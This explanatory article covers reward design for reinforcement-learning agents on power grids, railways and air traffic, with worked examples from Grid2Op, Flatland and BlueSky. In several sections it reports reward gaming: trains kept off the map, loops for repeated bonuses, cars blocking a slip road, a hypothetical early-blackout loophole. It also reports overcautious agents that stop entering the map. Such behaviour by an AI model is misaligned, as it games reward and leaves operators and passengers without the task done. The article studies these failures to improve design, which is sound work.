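# Reward design for reinforcement-learning agents that control power grids, railways and air traffic

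## Three networks, their operators and the basic terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the expected total reward. Reward design means deciding what earns reward and how much. In chess this is easy because a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. On a power grid, on a railway or in an airspace, the reward has to combine money, delay, fuel and emissions in one number without ever making it worthwhile to break a safety limit.

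Human operators run these networks today. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for all three networks, held a workshop with several of the operators' employers: the grid companies RTE (France) and TenneT (Netherlands), the railways Deutsche Bahn and SBB (Switzerland), and the air navigation service NAV Portugal. The resulting paper, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), describes control rooms that differ physically in almost every way but have much in common. In all three networks, operators have little time and uncertain forecasts, choose from a very large set of possible actions, and have conflicting objectives.

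### An overloaded power line

Current heats a power line and makes it sag. According to the tutorial notebook *Power Grid 101*, if nobody acts, the line may sag far enough to touch a tree, and then the tree can catch fire or the line can break. Each line therefore has a thermal limit. If the current stays above that limit for too long, protective equipment automatically disconnects the line. Its power then moves to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout.

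Suppose a line carries 108% of its limit. The operator can change how lines, generators and loads are connected at a substation, which reroutes power (a topology action). The operator can also order power plants to change their planned output (redispatch), limit the output of wind and solar farms (curtailment), or charge and discharge batteries. Topology actions are usually cheaper because the operator doesn't have to pay anyone to produce more or less. According to Mussi and colleagues, engineers look for the right action largely by hand, relying on experience and testing candidates in a simulation tool. Each candidate has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If the line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a power plant needs 10 minutes to change its output, the operator has 5 minutes to choose redispatch.

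The operator wants low redispatch costs, as much renewable output as the grid can take, and a bearable workload, all within limits set by law and physics. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs transmission grid operation in the EU, requires each grid company to set current and voltage limits for its equipment and keep the grid within them. The company must also meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the elements still in operation to stay within their limits after the loss of an element. To check this, the company simulates a list of possible failures at least once every 15 minutes.

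The limits on current include "transitory admissible overloads", meaning that a line may exceed its permanent rating for a short time. The N-1 criterion also has exceptions, which any version written for a machine has to include. It does not apply during switching sequences, or while the operator is preparing and activating a remedy. It also does not apply where the consequences would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise.

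Under the regulation, companies must choose the most effective and economically efficient remedies, and consider the risk that a topology change will fail or cause a short circuit. An operator who acts early pays to prevent a problem that may never occur. Mussi and colleagues describe this as weighing an event's impact against its probability, which usually comes from statistical studies of past events.

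### A broken-down train

SBB runs more than 10,000 trains on a typical day, on a network with more than 13,000 switches and 32,000 signals, according to Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) in *Flatland-RL*. When a train breaks down, the trains behind it have to wait or take another route, which may use track that other trains had booked. A dispatcher in a regional control centre has minutes to decide what to do, and can change a train's speed, route or platform, or the order in which trains pass a junction. Researchers call this the vehicle rescheduling problem. Exact methods for it exist, but the number of combinations grows so fast that most dispatching still depends on human expertise, according to Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*.

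The dispatcher wants trains to be punctual, but keeping one train on time can delay another. Holding a regional train for two minutes may save an express five, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many passengers each carries, who will miss a connection, and what priority the railway gives to freight. Mussi and colleagues also describe a network-wide conflict, in which running more trains serves more people but strains resources and can reduce punctuality and comfort.

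A dispatcher may not override the signalling rules to reduce delays. In conventional signalling, a train may not enter a section of track that another train occupies, and interlocking equipment prevents conflicting routes from being set.

### Two aircraft, or one crowded sector

Two air traffic control decisions matter here, and they are made on different time scales. One is how to keep aircraft on converging paths apart. The controller can tell one of them to turn, change speed, climb or descend. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes an assistant for part of this choice, with one output for changes of speed and another for changes of angle. The controller must maintain a minimum separation, which for aircraft under radar control between airports is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Within that limit,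 the controller wants short routes, low fuel use and few instructions.

The supervisor makes the other decision, which is when to split or merge sectors of airspace. Each sector has its own controllers, and when one becomes too busy the supervisor can split it if there are staff to work the new sector. When traffic thins, the supervisor merges sectors again. Mussi and colleagues note that supervisors have no integrated decision-support system for this and piece together information from several platforms. They make some of these decisions an hour or two ahead, for instance when the military is about to activate a zone, and others within minutes, when a controller falls ill or a neighbouring sector becomes overloaded.

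This work involves two conflicts. Allowing more aircraft into a sector increases capacity, but it also increases workload and the risk of a critical event. Late route changes help the supervisor respond to events, but they make traffic less predictable for everyone planning around it. Below a sector's capacity, workload is worth reducing if other goals don't suffer too much, but at capacity it becomes a limit. A designer has to decide where to switch from one treatment to the other.

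### The terms of reinforcement learning

The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). AI4REALNET's position paper, by Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, uses it for all three networks. An MDP has five parts:

- a set of **states** *S*, where a state describes the situation at one moment;
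- a set of **actions** *A* open to the agent;
- **transition probabilities** *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a **reward** function *R*(*s*, *a*), which gives the number the agent receives for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- a **horizon** *H*, the number of steps in an episode.

The agent chooses its actions by a **policy** π, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work the policy is usually a neural network. The sum of the rewards over one episode is the **return**. Because chance affects what happens, the same policy can produce different returns on different days, and training therefore aims at the average. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return:

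$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Many papers drop the fixed horizon and use a **discount factor** γ instead, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ sets how strongly an agent prefers immediate rewards to later ones. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward one hour away keeps about 89% of its weight, and a reward one day away (288 steps) keeps less than 6%. An agent trained this way has little reason to accept a lower reward now to avoid trouble tomorrow. With γ = 0.999, a reward one day away keeps about 75% of its weight.

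The overloaded line fits this model well. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision precisely for a simulated grid, and most of the table follows that description.

| Term | The overloaded line |
|---|---|
| State | Current on each line as a share of its limit; number of steps each overloaded line has spent above its limit; connections at each substation; output of plants and batteries; equipment still in its waiting period after the last switching |
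| Action | At most one substation change and one line switching per region and step; changes to plant output, curtailment and storage; or doing nothing |
| Transition | The physics of power flow, changes in demand and weather, sudden outages, automatic disconnection of lines |
| Reward | For example, the negative of what the step cost, with a large loss for a blackout |
| Policy | A neural network that takes in the measurements and puts out an action |
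| Horizon | 288 steps of five minutes, for one day |

In an MDP, the next state may depend only on the present state and action, but whether a line disconnects depends on how long it has been overloaded. The step counter in the first row records this duration as part of the present state. Without it, the agent could not tell whether an overloaded line was one step away from disconnecting. Other facts, such as tomorrow's wind or the next lightning strike, stay hidden however the designer defines the state. A model with such hidden facts is a partially observable MDP.

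An invented example shows how the expected return determines the agent's choice. Redispatch would relieve the line but incur a penalty of 2 units per step for six steps, for a return of −12. A topology action carries no penalty itself, but in one case out of twenty it starts a cascade that ends in a blackout. If the designer has set the reward for a blackout at −200, the topology action has an expected return of −10, and a well-trained agent will choose it. If the designer has set that reward at −300, with the physics, probabilities and action penalties unchanged, the expected return is −15, and the agent will redispatch.

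For railways, researchers often give each train its own agent. The next state then depends on the combined actions of all the agents, and the designer must also decide whether they share one reward or receive separate ones.

### Three simulators

Agents learn by trial and error in simulators because mistakes on a live network could cause blackouts or collisions. Each of the three networks has an open-source simulator that researchers commonly use.

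**Grid2Op**, from RTE, simulates a transmission grid as demand, generation and the weather change. Each step usually represents five minutes. The agent can switch lines, rearrange substations, redispatch power plants and use storage. On a large test grid, it has more than 65,000 switching actions and about 200 continuous settings to choose from. The documentation lists the possible disruptions: planned maintenance, sudden outages, deliberate attacks, and the automatic disconnection of lines that are overloaded for too long or by too much. An episode ends early if a load or generator is disconnected, if the grid splits into parts, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. Failing the N-1 test does not end an episode, so a lack of N-1 security affects the agent only when an outage occurs. The documentation lists protection against voltage violations as a future addition.

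A simulator's rules can shape a controller's behaviour, as an entry in AI4REALNET's 2026 grid challenge shows. In the challenge, a simulated opponent disconnects lines, but it starts no new attack in a region where one of its possible targets is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller that plans ahead by simulation and uses no learned policy. It completed 189 of the 208 final test scenarios. The controller deliberately kept selected lines switched off to prevent some attacks, a tactic the team states depends on the benchmark's rule. On a real grid, a storm can cause an outage even where a line is already out of service, so the tactic would reduce spare capacity without preventing the outage.

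**Flatland**, which SBB and Deutsche Bahn developed with AI researchers, represents a railway as a grid of square cells containing track. Each cell can hold one train. At every step, each train can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop, or carry on as before. Steps have equal length, but Mohanty and colleagues don't give their real duration. Trains break down at random and block the track for several steps. If a train tries to enter an occupied cell, the simulator replaces the move with "carry on as before". This prevents collisions, so the agent never has to learn the central rule of signalling, which is to keep trains off occupied track. The remaining danger is deadlock, in which trains block one another for the rest of the episode.

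Flatland also doesn't define good traffic. Castagna and colleagues prioritize the share of trains that arrive and avoiding deadlock, and treat reducing total delay as desirable but secondary. They trained one policy to decide when trains depart and another to route them, which nearly doubled the number of trains reaching their destinations compared with earlier approaches and kept deadlocks below 5%. Their tests had 7 to 80 trains, all running at the same speed, and were much simpler than SBB's daily operations.

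**BlueSky**, from the Delft University of Technology, simulates air traffic worldwide. The university's page, TU Delft's *BlueSky*, lists models of aircraft performance, autopilots and conflict detection, and explains that users direct the traffic with typed commands or timed scripts. The simulator sets no single interval between an agent's decisions, because developers choose how often the code in their extensions runs, as Hoekstra (2025) explains in slides on BlueSky. A companion library for reinforcement learning, *BlueSky-Gym* by Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024), has seven practice tasks, such as leaving a busy sector or merging into a line of aircraft before landing. The agent steers one aircraft by changing its heading, speed or vertical speed, while the others follow fixed logic. Unlike in Flatland, the agent has to learn to keep clear of other traffic. None of the seven tasks involves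 splitting a sector.

### AI4REALNET and its claim about rewards

The EU's Horizon Europe programme and Switzerland fund AI4REALNET, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIODP's catalogue entry *AI4REALNET*. Its partners include universities, research institutes and the network operators. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the EU's research portal CORDIS, lists the three arrangements the project studies: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by a trustworthy AI. The project develops its methods on Grid2Op, Flatland and BlueSky.

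In their 2024 position paper, Mussi and colleagues write that a misleading reward is one of the main reasons reinforcement learning fails at a task, and that a good reward can be hard to write even for a simple task. The following sections examine this claim. Real networks make the problem harder because they combine multiple constraints, objectives and safety requirements. Mussi and colleagues suggest two methods that could help. In human-in-the-loop training, which the project already uses, people contribute their expertise while the agent learns. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm infers a reward from what experts do. Mussi and colleagues expect IRL to make an agent's behaviour more reliable and perhaps easier for operators to accept. They also note that it needs a great deal of computation on networks of this size and depends on good recordings of experts who have time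 to take part.

Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* that many operating preferences and safety requirements on a power grid are difficult to express in numerical rewards alone. They therefore combine a reward based on physics with occasional judgements from a language model, which human experts check and correct.

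## Adding the objectives up in one reward

The simplest way to turn several objectives into one reward is a weighted sum. The designer writes a term for each objective, multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

$$R(s,a) = w_1 r_1(s,a) + w_2 r_2(s,a) + \dots + w_n r_n(s,a)$$

Researchers call any reduction of several objectives to a single number scalarisation. In a weighted sum, the weights set how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. If a minute of delay has a weight of 1 and a skipped stop has a weight of 50, the agent gains by skipping the stop whenever this saves more than 50 minutes of delay. A large enough gain elsewhere can therefore outweigh any penalty in the sum, even the penalty for an action that an operator must never take. Each set of weights also gives only one compromise, and finding the whole range of compromises (the Pareto front) takes other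 methods.

### Survival, overloads and cost on a power grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, built 39 standard control tasks on top of Grid2Op, with help from several grid companies. The agent has to keep a simulated grid running for a month. After each step it receives

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

- $R_{\text{survive}}$, between 0 and 1, is a positive constant for each step the grid stays in operation, scaled by the length of the episode.
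- $R_{\text{overload}}$, between −1 and 1, adds up the spare capacity on all lines. An overloaded line counts as negative, and a disconnected line brings a fixed penalty.
- $R_{\text{cost}}$, between −1 and 0, charges for redispatch and for energy lost on the way.

The team tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each weight and kept the values that performed best. These were α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, with η = 0.3 for agents that change the topology and η = 0.6 for agents that redispatch. The weights are therefore training settings, not estimates of what a grid company would pay to avoid an overload. Survival got the lowest value tried, although the team judges its agents by how long the grid survives. This is probably because overloads appear well before a blackout, so the overload term gives the agent earlier feedback.

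Because the overload term is a sum, spare capacity on one line can offset an overload on another. Suppose a grid has 20 lines and the scaling divides by 20. With 19 lines at 50% of their limits and one at 108%, the term is 0.47. If the agent reroutes power so that the worst line falls to 95% and the others rise to 55%, the term drops to 0.43. The agent loses reward for removing the overload, at least until the simulator disconnects the line and the fixed penalty applies.

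The formula has no separate penalty for a blackout. A blackout ends the episode, so the agent loses all later rewards, and the discount factor determines how much those are worth. The team chose γ = 0.9, the lowest value it tried. A step can earn at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and an endless series of such steps is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4. For a redispatching agent, one step at the top of the cost scale reduces the reward by 0.6. Ignoring any effect on the overload term, the agent would accept a blackout risk of at least 0.6 / 4 = 15% to avoid that step.

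The reward has no term for several things an operator cares about: N-1 security, voltage, the operator's workload and the wear that switching causes. It also has no separate term for emissions or for curtailed wind and solar power. Marchesini and colleagues note that experts still debate how often equipment can switch safely. They also note that operators try to prevent overheating at all costs, which the simulator's automatic disconnections don't fully capture.

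Adding terms can also make an agent worse at its main task. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared six rewards on a 14-substation grid, using an agent that plans by simulating sequences of actions. The simplest reward gives 1 for each step the grid operates and 0 for a blackout or an illegal action. With it, the agent kept the grid running for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps. The agent managed 4,484 steps with a reward that had four terms: redispatch cost and power loss (weight 30), overloads (200), distance from the normal topology (20) and spare capacity (3).

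Zetto and colleagues suggest that penalties for small rises in line loading made the search abandon sequences that contained the decisive switching action. Their comparison favors the plain reward, however, because they scored agents only on survival. The agents could only change the topology, so they couldn't use redispatch, which is expensive. The search also let the agent predict blackouts, which Marchesini and colleagues' agents had to learn to do from experience. The result is good evidence against adding extra terms to the reward for a survival task, but it doesn't help a company that also has to keep costs down.

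### Delay and arrival on a railway

Flatland's developers have changed its reward several times, mostly to bring it closer to a real timetable. In the 2020 competition, each train lost 1 point for every step until it arrived, whether it was moving, standing or waiting to enter the map (Laurent, Schneider and colleagues, 2021, *Flatland Competition 2020*). If all the trains arrived, each received an extra point. Mohanty and colleagues give the general formula, which has one weight for a train's own result and another for the shared bonus, so that a designer can adjust how strongly the reward encourages cooperation.

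Before version 3, these trains had no timetable and could depart and arrive at any time, according to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competitions. Version 3 gave each train a time window and mixed fast passenger trains with slow freight trains, as *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines* (2023) describes. Its new reward, set out in AIcrowd's *Flatland Environment*, came only at the end of the episode and depended on lateness.

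Version 4 of Flatland added intermediate stops and an optional penalty for crashes, according to the Flatland Association's *Environment*. The association lists the default values in *flatland.envs.rewards module* and the values for the 2026 competition in *Evaluation Metrics*.

| Version | What a train loses |
|---|---|
| 2020 competition | 1 for each step before arrival |
| Flatland 3 | 1 for each step late; if still under way at the end, its projected lateness; if it never departed, its shortest travel time multiplied by a cancellation factor |
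| Flatland 4, default values | As in Flatland 3, with a cancellation factor of 1; also 1 for skipping an intermediate stop, 0.2 per step of lateness there and 0.5 per step of early departure |
| 2026 competition | 1 for each step late; at least 100 for not arriving; 5 times the shortest travel time for never departing; 50 for skipping a stop; 0.5 per step of lateness or early departure at a stop; 250 for a collision |

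The cancellation factor decides when it pays to cancel a train. Suppose a journey takes at least 40 steps. With the default factor of 1, cancelling costs 40, so the agent gains by cancelling any train that would otherwise arrive more than 40 steps late. With the 2026 factor of 5, the threshold is 200 steps. Short journeys are an exception. Cancelling a 15-step journey costs 75, while a train that departs and fails to arrive loses at least 100. If the agent doubts that such a train will get through, it may do better to leave it at the station. (These sums leave out intermediate stops.)

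In the 2026 competition, the penalty for skipping a stop equals that for 50 steps of delay, and the simulator doesn't force trains to make their stops (Flatland Association, *ECML 2026*). The penalty for a collision, defined as an attempt to enter an occupied cell, equals that for 250 steps, although signalling rules forbid such a move no matter how much time it might save.

The reward also leaves out passengers, missed connections, energy and the dispatcher's workload. It weights every train equally, so a delay to a full train counts the same as a delay to an almost empty one.

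### Separation and flight time in the air

*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) has a complete reward for an aircraft that must reach a waypoint while keeping clear of other traffic:

| Event | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.001 | The flight continues |
| Arrival without a collision | +1.0 | The episode ends |
| Loss of separation (closer than 10 km) | −0.5 per event | The flight continues |
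| Near mid-air collision (closer than 0.2 km) | −1.0 | The episode ends |
| Leaving the airspace, or taking more than 1,000 steps | About −0.5 | The episode ends |

This reward accounts for fuel only through flight time and does not limit the number of instructions. The penalty for a loss of separation is the same whether the aircraft are 9.9 km or 0.3 km apart.

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) includes a term that discourages frequent instructions and a condition of fewer than 30 actions per aircraft. Its separation penalty is small while the predicted minimum distance is well above 5 nautical miles and rises steeply near that limit. Another term penalises distance from the centre of the route, gently at first and then sharply towards the edge of the sector.

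In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026), an aircraft earns reward for flying near its desired speed only if no conflict lies ahead. During a conflict it receives only penalties, so speed can't compensate for danger within the same step. But the agent maximises the sum over the whole flight, so the reward it earns for speed before and after a conflict can offset the penalties.

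### A blackout with a probability of 1 in 10,000

Any reward that prices a disaster also fixes the risk the agent will accept. Suppose a grid is under strain. Redispatch costs 10 and removes the danger. Doing nothing is free, but in 1 case out of 10,000 it leads to a blackout, for which the designer has set a penalty *L*. The expected cost of doing nothing is *L*/10,000, so the agent gains by paying for redispatch only if

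$$\frac{L}{10{,}000} > 10, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L > 100{,}000$$

A designer might choose a blackout penalty of 1,000 because it looks large next to 10. The agent then earns the most reward by doing nothing and allowing the occasional blackout.

A penalty of 200,000 makes redispatch the better choice on paper, but the agent still has to learn this from experience. Suppose it meets the situation once per episode, trains for 1,000 episodes and does nothing each time. The probability that it never sees a blackout is

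$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

The learned policy therefore depends more on whether a blackout happens to occur during training than on the size of the penalty. About 90% of training runs contain no blackout, so redispatch costs 10, doing nothing costs 0, and the agent learns to do nothing. It would learn the same with a penalty of 200 million. About 9% of runs contain a single blackout. In these, doing nothing costs an average of 200 per episode, ten times the true figure of 20, and the agent learns to redispatch. It would also learn to redispatch from one blackout at a penalty of 50,000, even though doing nothing is the better choice at that penalty.

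A larger penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it increases the random variation in returns as fast as it increases the expected difference between the two options. If a blackout has probability *p* and penalty *L*, the expected difference is less than *pL*, while the standard deviation of the return is about √*p* · *L*. Their ratio stays below √*p*, which here is 0.01. Whatever the penalty, the agent needs at least 10,000 tries before the expected difference is as large as the sampling error.

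Simulating enough episodes to observe rare blackouts takes a long time. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.11 seconds per step on a grid of 14 substations, or almost 15 minutes for a simulated month. If each episode lasts a month, a 95% chance of seeing at least one blackout requires about 30,000 episodes, or ten months of continuous simulation. Estimating the risk to within about 10% requires around a million episodes, or 28 years. Running simulators in parallel shortens the wait, but real grids are far larger than this one.

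Very large penalties also make the agent overcautious. With a penalty of 10 million, the agent gains by redispatching whenever it estimates the risk of a blackout at more than one in a million. No neural network can estimate such small probabilities accurately from a few thousand episodes, so after a single blackout the agent may pay for redispatch in many harmless situations that look similar.

Railway agents show a comparable effect. Laurent and colleagues report that agents could learn never to enter the map when penalties for unwanted behaviour were too strict. The team Netcetera gave its largest penalty for deadlock and described its agent as too "cautious", because the agent kept too few trains on large maps at once. The penalty may not be the only cause, since the team also used priorities between trains.

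The other problem is unstable learning. Many algorithms train a neural network to predict returns and correct it in proportion to its error. An unexpected penalty of 100,000 produces a correction about 10,000 times as large as an unexpected cost of 10, and it changes the predictions for other situations too. Developers often limit the size of corrections, as Fabrizio and colleagues did, but once a correction reaches the limit, a penalty ten times larger has no more effect. Dividing all rewards by 100,000 keeps the numbers small, but it shrinks the redispatch cost of 10 to 0.0001, which can easily be lost in the network's ordinary prediction errors.

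Making the disaster more common in training and reducing the penalty to match works better. If the designer changes the simulator so that doing nothing causes a blackout in 1 of every 100 episodes, the break-even penalty falls from 100,000 to 1,000, and a run of 1,000 episodes contains about ten blackouts. The expected penalty stays the same, provided the designer knows the real probability, which is rarely certain for a large blackout.

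Alternatively, the designer can penalise a warning sign that appears more often than a blackout, such as an overloaded line. The agent gets feedback sooner, but the result depends on how well the designer has guessed the connection between overloads and blackouts.

### Checking the aircraft reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) gives eight checks for rewards. They were designed for self-driving cars, but most apply equally well to aircraft. One check is to write down several possible outcomes, rank them as a sensible person would, and see whether the reward ranks them in the same order. The table applies this check to the reward in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*. It adds up the rewards without discounting and assumes that a colliding aircraft first incurs the penalty for losing separation.

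| Flight | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival after 300 steps | 1 − 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Arrival after 300 steps with one loss of separation | 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Safe arrival after 900 steps | 1 − 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No conflict, but out of time after 1,000 steps | −1.0 − 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Collision at step 100 | −0.1 − 0.5 − 1.0 | −1.6 |

The reward fails this check twice. It ranks the long, safe flight below the short one that broke the separation limit. It also makes a collision only slightly worse than running out of time, although any controller would let an aircraft circle for an hour to avoid a collision.

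Another check is to find the level of risk at which the agent is indifferent between a safe option and a dangerous one. Suppose a detour guarantees a safe arrival after 400 steps, for a return of 0.6. The direct route takes 300 steps and returns 0.7 if all goes well, but with probability *p* it ends in a collision at step 150, for a return of −1.65. The two options are equal when

$$0.7(1-p) - 1.65p = 0.6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.043$$

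The agent would accept a collision risk of about 4% to save 100 steps. For it to refuse any risk above one in ten million, the loss from a collision would have to be about a million times the value of a safe arrival. A loss that large would cause the same training problems as in the blackout example.

Knox and colleagues also look for loopholes, missing attributes and redundant ones, and this reward has all three. An aircraft that leaves the airspace at step 100 gets −0.6, so an agent that is unlikely to arrive in time gains by flying out. The reward omits the number of instructions, and it counts time twice, once at every step and again at the time limit.

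### Rewards for progress

Another of Knox and colleagues' checks concerns reward shaping, which means giving extra reward for intermediate progress. An agent rewarded only for reaching its destination may need thousands of attempts to get there once. Extra reward for getting closer lets it start learning sooner, but can also change which policy is best.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, for instance the negative of a train's distance to its destination. For a move from *s* to *s*′, the agent receives the extra reward

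$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials between the first and last states cancel out. Every policy begins with the same starting potential, and the designer can set the potential of all final states to zero. Shaping then adds the same constant to the expected return of every policy, so the best policy does not change. In tasks without an end, discounting reduces the last term to zero if the potentials are bounded. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping reward that depends on states and actions changes the best policy in at least one task.

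The winning reinforcement-learning team in Flatland's 2020 competition, JBR_HSE, trained its agents with a shaped reward. Laurent and colleagues give it as

$$0.01\,\Delta d \;-\; 5\,[\text{deadlocked}] \;+\; 10\,[\text{arrived}]$$

where Δ*d* is the distance the train has gained on its destination since its previous position. Without discounting, this distance term has the potential-based form, apart from the condition on final states. A train that moves ten cells closer and ten cells back gains nothing.

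The deadlock penalty doesn't have this form, because the train never gets the 5 points back, so it changes which policy is best. If we ignore the small distance term and assume that each of the other two terms applies once, a train that stays off the map gets 0. A train that enters and arrives with probability *q*, or else ends in deadlock, gets 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) on average, so entering is worthwhile if *q* is greater than one third. With a deadlock penalty of 50, *q* would have to be greater than five sixths. Trains can therefore learn to stay off the map when the penalty is large, even if the algorithm learns perfectly.

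Fabrizio and colleagues used potential-based shaping on a grid of 14 substations, with one agent for each of the 20 power lines and a manager that chooses which agent acts. A single reward for the whole grid gives each agent little information about the effect of its own action. The team used a method by Adamczyk and colleagues in which the potential is the agent's current estimate of how much reward will follow from a state. The designer doesn't have to invent a potential, but the estimate changes during training, while the 1999 proof assumes a fixed potential.

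Shaping had mixed results. On ten validation episodes, the complete system kept the grid running for an average of 5,452 steps with shaping and 5,667 without. On ten test episodes, it averaged 6,114 steps with shaping and 5,324 without. Because the direction of the effect differed between two such small sets, this is weak evidence either way. By contrast, removing the expert demonstrations used in training cut the test result to 1,878 steps. Fabrizio and colleagues call the effect of shaping "less evident" on this grid and expect it to matter more on larger ones, which they have yet to test.

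### The reward and the score

The reward used to train an agent can differ, for good reasons, from the score people use to judge the result. In *reward function and reward information*, Marc-Oliver, a participant in an early Flatland competition, asked whether the simulator should calculate rewards at all. The organisers replied that the built-in reward was mostly for scoring and encouraged participants to design their own for training.

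Marchesini and colleagues train agents on survival, overloads and cost but score them on survival alone. Two agents that survive the whole month get the same score even if one spends ten times as much on redispatch. They also found that agents trained without constraints exceeded the limits on line overloads, which the score doesn't show. Without added operator rules, a standard algorithm that changes the topology kept the 14-substation grid running for 74% of the month, and three larger grids for only 4% to 7%.

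Flatland's 2020 score averaged all trains' rewards on each map, rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1, and added up the results over the maps a team completed in eight hours. JBR_HSE brought 78.5% of its trains to their destinations and Netcetera 88.1%, but JBR_HSE scored 214 points to Netcetera's 181 because it completed 336 maps and Netcetera completed 229. A railway that cares mainly about reliable arrivals might have preferred Netcetera's agent. A planning program that used no learning beat both, with 98.6% of trains arriving and 298 points.

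The 2026 competition also uses the summed rewards as its score, but it caps each train's loss at the maximum number of steps in the episode. Once a train reaches that cap, further delays, skipped stops and collisions no longer lower the score, although they still count in the reward. An agent trained directly on the score would therefore have no reason to avoid further penalties for that train.

### Trains that never depart

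The clearest documented cases of a reward rising while the task fails come from railways. In a forum thread titled *rewards function calculation bug*, a participant in an early Flatland competition reported that trains incurred no penalty until they entered the map. An agent could therefore raise its total reward by keeping some trains off the map. The organisers confirmed the problem, which they had noticed while training their own agents, and suggested that participants subtract 1 from the reward per step for each waiting train.

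According to another thread, *mean reward and mean normalized reward*, the organisers ranked teams first by the number of trains that arrived and used the reward only to break ties. Under that rule, leaving trains at the station couldn't win the competition, but an agent trained on the reward could still learn to do it.

By 2020 the official reward penalized waiting and moving trains equally at each step, which closed this loophole. The teams then created new loopholes in their own rewards. Besides the trains that never entered, Laurent and colleagues describe agents that exploited a large reward for reaching an intermediate goal and never went on to their destinations. Every piece of track in that competition was part of a loop, so a badly designed bonus could reward a train repeatedly for passing the same point.

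Deadlocks are a different kind of failure, because the reward already penalized them. Mohanty and colleagues found that trains controlled by their trained agents often blocked one another, even though a blocked train lost 1 per step until the episode ended. The objective was sound, but the agents hadn't learned to coordinate, and a new reward might help them learn faster.

The rule that a blackout ends the episode could create a similar loophole on a power grid. The developers of a driving simulator maintained by Farama forbid negative rewards because an agent that expects only losses may do better by crashing early. In Marchesini and colleagues' reward, a redispatching agent can lose up to 0.9 in a step with severe overloads and high costs. If it expected many such steps, an early blackout would give it a higher return than keeping the grid running. The team doesn't report any agent doing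 this, and the reward for survival discourages it.

An older example from road traffic shows how such a loophole can stay hidden. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) includes a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway. The agent, which controlled some of the cars, was meant to shorten journeys but was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small neural networks behaved sensibly, but those with larger networks blocked the slip road, so that traffic already on the motorway kept moving fast while the cars behind them waited. Testing the reward only on the small networks would not have revealed the problem.

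## Writing safety limits as constraints

In a weighted sum, every disaster has a price at which the agent will accept it. A designer can avoid naming that price by stating the limit itself, for example that lines on a grid may be overloaded for at most 50 steps a month. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward of an ordinary MDP and adds one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with a threshold $d_i$. A cost in this sense is a count of something unwanted, such as overloaded lines. Money stays in the reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep every expected cost within its threshold:

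$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m$$

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the constrained MDP to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describe it as the prevalent model in research on safe reinforcement learning. One practical advantage is that operators can debate where to set a threshold. A grid engineer may have a view on allowing 50 overloaded steps a month, but probably not on a penalty weight of 0.3.

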